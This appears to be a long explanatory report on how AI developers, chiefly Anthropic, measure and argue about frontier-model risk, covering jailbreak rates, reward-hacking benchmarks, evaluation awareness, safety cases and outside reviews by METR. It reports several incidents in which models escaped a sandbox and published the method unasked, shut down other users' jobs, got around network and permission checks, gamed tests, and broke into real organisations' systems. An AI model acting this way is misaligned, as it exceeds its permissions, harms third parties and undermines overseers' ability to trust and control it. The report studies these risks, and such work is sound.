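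Outside tests make it possible to compare developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in one attempt. For biological weapons, this was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try more than once, but their attempts are not independent, because they learn from their failures and developers can ban their accounts. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance on each would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts. One success would still provide far less than the sustained help that Anthropic worries about.

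### The model's own behaviour

A model can behave better than its predecessors and still be more dangerous. Anthropic called Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected partners, the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin on nearly every measure. It also believed that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on harder climbs, where a mistake has worse consequences.

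A more capable model can do more damage when it acts wrongly, especially if it is good at hacking. It may also solve problems in ways its users find hard to follow. Because it usually does well, users give it more freedom and check its work less often.

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in its own offices, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and the model shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user. The final version still took reckless shortcuts in lower-stakes work, but Anthropic had not seen it do anything as severe.

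The model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored during internal use. Anthropic later reported the same upper limit for Mythos 5.1. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of the monitored completions, and Anthropic saw it only in earlier versions. In training, where conditions were different, the model tried to get past network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

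Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, breaks the risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Better alignment makes an attempt less likely, while greater skill at getting around restrictions makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Anthropic rated the combined risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it considered tolerable for this model. It said the same standard of work would not be good enough for much more capable models.

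The number of faults a model commits depends as much on how heavily people use it as on its fault rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model commits a serious fault in one of every million tasks and people give it 100 million tasks a day, which results in 100 serious faults a day. If the next model has half the fault rate but people use it twice as much, there will still be 100 faults a day. If its greater capabilities also make each fault five times as damaging, the daily damage will be five times higher.

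| Invented case | Tasks a day | Faults per million tasks | Faults a day | Damage per fault | Damage a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100 million | 1 | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Half the fault rate, twice the use | 200 million | 0.5 | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| The same, with a more capable model | 200 million | 0.5 | 100 | $5,000 | $500,000 |

Safeguards reduce these totals. If monitoring stopped 90% of faults before they did damage, the daily damage in the last case would fall to $50,000. Developers can measure the fault rate, at least roughly, and they know how much people use their models. The damage from each fault is much harder to estimate, because one rare disaster could outweigh thousands of small errors. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has warned that cheating could do more harm even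 if models don't cheat more often.

### From test rates to ordinary use

A developer can't simply take the fault rate for such a calculation from a public test. Gray Swan's tracker also measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work by taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

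A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, and a company choosing an agent should take it seriously. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

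The 62.8% cheating rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is an average across Gray Swan's scenarios, and it doesn't establish how often the model cheats on the work people give it. A customer may give an agent thousands of tasks of one kind and none of another. A test of cheating also has to offer an opportunity to cheat, which many ordinary tasks do not. If only one task in 1,000 offered a comparable shortcut, a model that took it 8% of the time would cheat on eight tasks in 100,000. The rate would be much higher for a customer whose tasks often offered such shortcuts.

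The measured rate of misbehavior can vary widely with the setting, as it does for Mythos Preview. In July 2026, AISI published results from hacking exercises in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all cheated at least occasionally. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), according to *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the results. Anthropic's ceiling of 0.01% for attempts to get around restrictions in internal use is hundreds of times lower than Mythos Preview's rate in the exercises, but the two figures measure different things. AISI counted whole runs, each of which could contain many actions, in exercises where the models' task was to break into computers. Anthropic counted single completions, most of them from ordinary work.

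Other agents can also change how often an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted then cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often they will cheat for a customer who runs them in teams.

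The count also depends on what the testers can detect. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US government's standards agency, similarly describes its figures as detections by its current tool, not as an absolute claim about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that software can reliably tell when an agent uses one. This method cannot count cheating by routes the testers did not think of.

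### Evaluation awareness

Because a model can suspect it is being tested without mentioning it, Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations. It had not used the method on earlier models, so the figure does not show whether the problem was getting worse.

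How much the 29% figure matters depends on which tests the model recognised. Suppose it suspected 29% of each kind of test, avoided every fault in those, and behaved normally in the rest. The measured fault rate would then be 71% of the true one, which would rarely overturn a claim that risk is low. But a test in which an agent finds unguarded passwords and a chance to sabotage its developer may look much more artificial than a routine coding task. If the model recognised nearly all the tests of severe misbehaviour, good results on them would be weak evidence that it would avoid such misbehaviour in real use.

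When a model may suspect that it is being tested, developers can make the tests more realistic, or suppress signs of suspicion in the model's internal activity and test it again. Anthropic did the latter for Mythos Preview, and it also checks how models behave in real use, where they have less reason to suspect a test. A claim of low risk is stronger when the results of these methods agree than when it rests on staged tests alone.

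The same problem could affect capability tests if a model deliberately performed badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview in internal use and found no instances of sandbagging.

### Saturated tests

Once models saturate a test of a dangerous ability, their scores can no longer show that a model is below a threshold. Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four parts of one set of biology tests, so a high score from a later model on those tests would not show whether it could do something more dangerous. The developer then has to find a harder test, assume the model has the ability, or rely on other evidence.

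Anthropic's assessment of automated research shows that confidence falls when the evidence is less direct. In February 2026, the company said its existing tests of this ability were becoming saturated. In April, it found that Mythos Preview's capabilities had grown faster than the earlier trend. It concluded that AI assistance with its research had not caused the jump and that the model had not crossed the company's threshold, but it held that conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

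A test can also fail to distinguish between models because they all behave well. On the honesty part of a suite of more than 100 coding tasks, Mythos Preview and two earlier models all scored close to the maximum. Frequent dishonesty on similar tasks is therefore unlikely, but the scores cannot show which model is most honest or reveal a fault that occurs once in a million tasks. Training may also have taught the models to do well on the test without changing how they behave elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says this is hard to rule out for the alignment tests that companies report, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

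### Short testing periods

Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours of alignment tests, the first time it had done so. A team ran about a dozen sets of tests, including a replay of a week's real coding requests and attempts to make the model steal its own parameters. The team found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

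In a retrospective, Anthropic found that the tests had put too little pressure on the model during long tasks, which its automated tester struggled to simulate. The short deadline had encouraged staff to focus on the most obvious failures. Staff also needed more transcripts, because many of the worst behaviours are rare. The company still thought the exercise was worthwhile and planned to repeat it with better preparation.

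Even when every test run is clean, the number of runs can limit what testers can claim. As a rule of thumb, if they see no faults in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 300 per million, or 30,000 faults a day in the invented example above. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs that resembled real use. Targeted tests can find faults with fewer runs by creating situations in which faults are likely, but only if testers have thought of those situations. A short test can therefore support a claim that common faults are absent, but a claim about rare faults needs monitoring in use, or safeguards that limit the damage when they occur.

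Outside evaluators have often had even less opportunity to find problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which tests models for misalignment, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to have the same access as employees so they can also examine a company's monitoring and its response to warning signs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October 2026, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

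## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Test results alone don't determine whether a developer should release a model. The developer has to reason from a jailbreak rate, a few exam scores and some worrying transcripts to the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, and some steps in that reasoning rest on untested assumptions. Anthropic writes its reasoning down in long risk reports (the August 2026 report has 186 pages), so outsiders can look for the weak steps.

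### Four common arguments

A developer may argue that its model is not capable enough to cause a particular harm, whatever its users or the model itself might attempt. If so, the developer has little need for stronger safeguards against that harm. In February 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be far from fully automating research and development in key fields, and rated the risk from automated research "very low". The only measures it listed against this risk were continuing to monitor the model's research abilities and checking it for dangerous goals.

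This argument assumes that the tests brought out everything the model can do. It also stops holding as models improve. Anthropic wrote in February that sabotage by AI would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed that work heavily. It called sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, but the company had moved a long way from the conditions under which it had considered sabotage very unlikely.

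Once a model is capable of causing harm, its developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent that harm. This argument assumes that the safeguards hold against the attacks people will actually make, and that they are switched on wherever the model runs. In February, Anthropic relied on its classifiers when it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It later discovered that contractors had been chatting with its models on feedback platforms without those classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it now rates the risk in February as "low" instead of "very low", and considers it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

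Another argument is that the new model is safer than the one it replaces. OpenAI could point out that GPT-6 Astra looked for ways around access warnings much less often than its predecessor. But this is reassuring only if the old model was safe enough and people use the new one in much the same way. Anthropic makes a related argument, treating Opus 4.6's similarity to past models as evidence that it was not deceiving its testers. Each large jump in ability weakens that evidence. Anthropic's August assessment includes among its limitations that dangerous abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Small increases in risk also add up. If each release raised the risk by 5%, it would double in about 15 releases.

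A developer can also concede that the risk is real and argue that the benefits outweigh it. It then has to find a way to compare the two and explain why it may accept the risk on behalf of the people who would be harmed. Companies rarely rely on one argument. They may say that a model probably can't do something dangerous, that safeguards would probably stop it if it could, and that rivals' models pose much of the same risk. Several arguments make a stronger case than one if no single mistake would undermine them all.

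### What a safety case adds

In a safety case, the developer has to explain how the evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. A system card can list dozens of reassuring results without explaining this. According to Feakins and colleagues, the argument in a safety case needs a clear structure and has to stand up to challenge. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

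For a public release of a model that knows a lot of biology, the main claim might be that the release will not give a novice the sustained help needed to make a weapon. To support this claim, the developer would have to show that a novice needs many accurate answers, that the classifiers block most of them, and that it would find and fix a lasting jailbreak before anyone could finish a project. It would also have to show that every account without classifiers belongs to someone it has vetted. A reviewer who asked for a list of those accounts might have found the contractors' platforms. The reviewer would have had less reason to ask if the developer had made only a general statement that classifiers protect the model.

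*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, fund research into them, and help build a group of outside reviewers. It also suggests they consider using the cases to check compliance with future regulation. Regulators could then reject a release because one necessary claim lacked support, even if the developer had followed its own procedures.

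OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines treat a rigorous safety case as an aspiration, which engineers can fall short of and still proceed, and OpenAI does not say it has met this standard. A safety case in the older sense is a condition for operating the system, so if an essential claim fails, the operator has to repair the case or stop. OpenAI's guidelines help organise evidence, but they do not guarantee customers that the argument for each model is complete.

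Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks that much of the discussion about auditing safety cases is premature. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do when they test hypotheses, and publish as much of it as possible. A safety case can still help them by showing which evidence is missing. But if the developer has no way to measure whether a model would try to escape control, dividing that question into smaller claims will not answer it.

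### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's August report includes an argument about misalignment that looks much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims and many sub-claims. The argument concerns models with powerful access inside an organisation. Such a model might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

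Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively undermine it. It could plant backdoors in code, or poison training data, to help later models. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments. The analysis covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

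To estimate the risk from misalignment that arises by itself in training, Anthropic divides such misalignment into three kinds, which are known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent. Known misalignment is bad behaviour the company has already seen, such as getting around permission checks. Pervasive misalignment would affect the model across a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular circumstances, perhaps when the model has a certain kind of access. Anthropic's analysis of the two unknown kinds deals with severe cases.

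For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

Adding the three products gives the total. Anthropic argues mostly in words, and it does not give a separate rating for every factor.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Would Anthropic mitigate the harm? |
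|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm, as low | Rated together with chance, as low | Likely |

The argument that known misalignment is an acceptable risk depends on the harm being small. Anthropic says its models sometimes break rules because they are trying too hard to finish a task, and that it has found no sign of a hidden plan. A model that worked against its developer nearly everywhere could do enormous damage, so the argument for pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on the problem being absent.

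Anthropic bases its judgement that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker judgements. It considers misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and separately based on the alignment assessment of the new ones. Experiments in which staff deliberately trained models to misbehave and a review of how the new models were trained each lead it to say "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and the new assessment relies on much the same assumption. If testers are bad at spotting a certain kind of deception, both reasons are weaker.

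Context-dependent misalignment is harder to rule out by testing, because testers may never create the situation that triggers it. For this risk, Anthropic again relies on the argument that its models have limited capabilities. A model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes, and Anthropic does not think its current models can.

The case for mitigation also has several steps. For reversible harm, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make repeated attempts, that many of them would happen where the company monitors, that the company would detect at least one, and that it could then deal with the problem. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time, leaving roughly a third of cases unmitigated. Repeated attempts are less helpful for stopping irreversible harm, because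 a model that copies itself to an outside computer may need to succeed only once. Anthropic makes a separate argument for that case.

### How one mistake can affect the whole estimate

Most of this argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to evaluate and control them. Finding no evidence of hidden misalignment is a good sign if models lack this ability, but models that have it might leave no evidence to find.

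How much a clean test result should reassure a developer depends on how likely its tests are to catch a problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and its tests never raise false alarms. If the tests would catch 90% of severely misaligned models, a clean result should lower that estimate to about 1%. If they would catch only 20%, it should lower the estimate only to about 8%. The developer would see the same test results in both cases, so it needs separate evidence of how good its tests are.

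The same weakness can affect mitigation. Imagine a 2% chance of unknown misalignment that would cause 1,000 units of harm if nothing stopped it, and suppose that safeguards leave 30% of the harm unmitigated:

0.02 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 6

The 30% may come from experience with ordinary misbehaviour, such as an agent that disables a permission check and describes what it did in its written reasoning. Unknown misalignment has already escaped the developer's tests. Whatever allowed it to do so, whether skill at deception or a trigger that nobody thought of, may also help it to escape monitoring. If 90% of the harm is left unmitigated, the result is three times as high:

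0.02 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 18

Poor tests could also mean that the 2% estimate was too low. At 8%, with 90% of the harm unmitigated, the expected harm would be 72 units, twelve times the original estimate. Multiplying the factors is valid only if each one is estimated for the case in which the earlier ones have already happened, so a safeguard's average success rate should not be used for the problems most likely to get past it.

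Anthropic partly allows for this by calling mitigation only "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive misalignment, compared with "likely" for known misalignment. But it also calls mitigation "likely" for context-dependent misalignment, which has escaped testing too. That rating is defensible, because monitoring covers far more situations than any test and might catch the misalignment when its trigger appears. This defence assumes that the model doesn't behave differently where it expects monitoring.

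Developers can partly test whether staff would notice a misaligned model by training a model to hide a bad tendency and asking a separate team to catch it. Anthropic has experience with deliberately misaligned models, but those models did not misbehave subtly, so catching them is better evidence that staff would notice obvious misbehaviour than that they would notice careful deception. Anthropic also became less confident in this evidence after the Hugging Face incident.

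### Why "very low" became "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In August, it rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. It still thought the evidence might support "very low", and it had not concluded that its models were secretly pursuing dangerous goals.

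Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the search had missed.

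In separate tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access while Mythos 5 tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its August risk report.

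These incidents weaken two parts of the misalignment argument. They show that behaviour Anthropic had considered fairly harmless, such as pushing too hard to complete a task, can lead a model to break into a stranger's computer. They also show that the company can overlook serious misbehaviour for months. The January case went unnoticed because of a gap in Anthropic's search, and there is no need to suppose that the model hid it. But a gap in the search can leave as much harm unmitigated as deliberate concealment by a model.

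Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This is fairly strong evidence that there were not many other obvious break-ins of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about subtle sabotage, which might not involve the internet and which a Claude model might struggle to recognise in another Claude model.

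### What METR concluded

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's arguments using material that the public could not see. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version that included five passages that were left out of the public one. METR also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It used this evidence again in May, when it examined the February report's section on automated research.

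In that review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence of overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", which matters more in a small survey, but METR's broader criticism did not depend on this error.

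METR also objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether the model could fully automate research, when AI could make research dangerously fast well before it did all the work. A company whose researchers make progress twice as fast has less time to find problems in each new model, even if people still make the important decisions.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because, since the release of Opus 4.6, its own evaluations had indicated that the model could not carry out research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. METR also published an updated review to reflect changes Anthropic planned to make to the report.

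Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

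The disagreement about why the risk is low matters for later models. If the risk is low because monitoring is effective, that monitoring may also provide some protection against the next model, but if it is low because the model can't carry out a complicated attack, a more capable successor could be able to. A company that accepted Anthropic's "low" rating in August would have to reassess the risk with each major release.

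In November, METR returned to the subject of automated research with much better access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15. It also thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date.

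In its public report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. Using one of Anthropic's leading indicators, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such a measurement. Anthropic's public statement may have been correct, but it gave readers too little idea of how close the company was to the threshold.

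| METR's review | What METR could see | Did it agree on the risk? | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research in the February report | Additional non-public material, including some from its March review | Yes, very low | The report's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion |
| October 2026, on misalignment in the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Yes, low, as a best guess | Limited capability explained the low risk better than safeguards or training did |
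| November 2026, on automated research in the August report | The private report and extensive other data | Yes, low | The models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |

Readers can't check all of METR's reasoning. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

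That reason is plausible for a study of how Anthropic speeds up its research, since rivals could copy what works. But the redactions also mean that outsiders have to trust the evaluator's judgement on a hard scientific question, which Cotra warns about. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. METR's agreement is still worth more than Anthropic's word alone, because METR saw the evidence and was willing to criticise the company, but it is worth less than a published argument that other researchers could test.

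### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

Even a low risk needs justification if the possible harm is large enough. In its February report, Anthropic said its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that the risks were low and that continuing this work kept the company "in position to carry out a number of potentially beneficial activities".

Anthropic groups the benefits under three headings: putting AI to especially beneficial uses, making safer practices practical for the industry, and informing the world about AI. The discussion takes about four pages of a report of more than 100, and the final comparison of risks with benefits takes less than one. In its summary, Anthropic describes the risks in words such as "very low" and puts no figure on the benefits.

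Without figures, it is hard to know what level of risk would fail the test. Suppose a company's models brought society $100 billion in benefits over a year, and the catastrophe in question would cost $100 trillion. The benefits would outweigh the expected cost only if the chance of causing the catastrophe that year was below one in 1,000. The company would pass easily at one in 50,000, when the expected cost would be $2 billion, and fail at one in 500, when it would be $200 billion, but someone might reasonably call either chance "very low".

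These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" to cover threats to human existence, among other things, and many people would refuse to assign a value to human survival. A developer could still give a range for the chance of catastrophe, name the benefits it is counting, and say how high the risk would have to be for it to stop. Readers could then dispute a particular assumption instead of accepting or rejecting the whole conclusion.

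Anthropic's test also uses the wrong comparison for a decision about a single release. It covers the company's activities as a whole, so the alternative seems to be a world without Anthropic at the frontier. A manager with a finished model has other choices, such as waiting three months, adding safeguards, or releasing to fewer customers. One release could do more harm than good even if the company's overall effect were positive. To justify releasing now, the manager should compare the benefits lost by waiting with the risk that waiting would remove.

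Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's strategy a "race to the top" in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic hopes to raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly, and Amodei says this works far better when the company is at the frontier. As evidence of good faith, he lists choices that cost Anthropic money, including adopting strong biological safeguards, delaying Mythos, and supporting California's SB 53.

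Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic include its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the end of its commitment to slow down alone if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei replies that the spending is ordinary business and that the company needed the flexibility. Computing power and faster research also keep Anthropic at the frontier, so Amodei sees them as a way of producing benefits, while Calvin sees them as part of the danger.

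The sacrifices on Amodei's list suggest that Anthropic takes safety seriously, but they do not show how much safer they have made the rest of the industry, or whether that gain outweighs the effect of another well-funded company advancing AI. To show that, Anthropic would need evidence of what its competitors would have done without its example. SB 53 is probably the best evidence it could offer, because the law also binds other developers, although several other groups helped shape the bill.

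Anthropic weighs the risks and benefits itself, and its staff and investors gain from continued development, while everyone is exposed to a catastrophe. Cotra points out that outside scientists would also suffer from a loss of control over AI but would gain much less from going faster, and she expects them to balance safety and speed differently. Even if Anthropic is sincere, it could give too much weight to benefits that depend on its own success. A public authority would also have biases, but it would at least have some claim to decide for the people exposed to the risk.

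### Whether safety frameworks imply too much confidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from advanced AI, makes the more basic objection that safety frameworks imply unjustified confidence. A policy with numbered thresholds and matching safeguards suggests that the developer knows which abilities will be dangerous, will notice them in time, and will have an adequate defence by then. If nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, a careful procedure for building one could make the project look safer than it is.

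Anthropic's record gives this objection some support. The company revised one February rating after finding a gap it had not considered in its report, and METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment. Readers may also mistake terms such as "low" and "somewhat likely" for measurements when they mostly express staff opinion. Engineers in older industries use similar words, but they can usually check them against records of past failures.

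The best defence of frameworks is that they make developers write down reasoning that others can criticise. METR could find the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had told it about the survey. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of periodic risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming information when it did not have to. A developer without a framework might well release the same model, and the public would know less about it.

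This is a good reason to publish risk assessments, but MIRI could accept it and still object to the releases. Disclosure makes people safer only if somebody acts on it. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. By late September, according to Cotra, Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some training to improve safety after the recent incidents. A developer could address more of MIRI's objection by saying in advance which rating, or which finding by an outside reviewer, would make it withhold a model.

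## Choosing who gets access

A developer that cannot make a finished model any safer can still choose who uses it. Limiting access reduces the number of people who can exploit the model, though it does not change what the model can do or how it behaves. It is also much faster than retraining, since a company can close an account in minutes.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one user in a million wants to carry out a serious cyberattack. Among 100 million users, there are 100 would-be attackers, and if safeguards stop 95 of them, five succeed. If the company instead gives the model to only 10,000 vetted users and removes the safeguards, the expected number of successful attackers is 0.01, or 500 times lower, even if the vetting catches nobody. But a single stolen account could give one more attacker access, so the risk would depend mostly on how well the company and its partners protect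 their accounts.

Vetting users does much less to prevent harm from misalignment than from misuse. A model with fewer users has fewer tasks that could go wrong, but an agent can still overstep its permissions while working for an honest engineer. It may also do more damage inside a bank or a browser company than on a student's laptop.

Developers have five main options, which they often combine. "General release" in the table means anyone can use the model's full abilities, subject to its refusal training and the developer's usual monitoring. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to a general release in cybersecurity, because Anthropic gave it no classifiers to block hacking requests.

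| Who gets access | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves | Cost to users | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Most misuse by outsiders | Theft, misuse by staff, misaligned actions inside the company and beyond it | Outsiders cannot use the model | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Most misuse by people without accounts | Stolen accounts, poor vetting, misaligned actions in partners' systems | Everyone else waits, and applicants face checks | Yes, by closing accounts |
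| Public version with restricted abilities | Most misuse in the blocked subjects | Jailbreaks, and harm in subjects the filters do not cover | Filters block some harmless requests, mostly in a few professions | Yes, but many customers lose a tool |
| General release | Only what refusals, monitoring and bans can stop | Misuse and faults on a large scale | Lowest | Yes, but many customers lose a tool |
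| Downloadable weights | None of the misuse risk, though users no longer depend on one supplier | Misuse with every safeguard removed | Users supply the computers | No |

Even if a developer can withdraw access to a model, doing so only prevents future use. The developer cannot take back an attack program the model has already written for someone.

### A head start for defenders

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

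Anthropic's reason was that the skills that help engineers repair software would also help criminals attack it. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to developers who cared less about safety, so it wanted defenders to find and fix the worst flaws first. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

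Anthropic noted in a footnote to the model's system card that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this. The policy has no threshold for hacking, so a close reader would not have predicted that the company would withhold the model. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the decision a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

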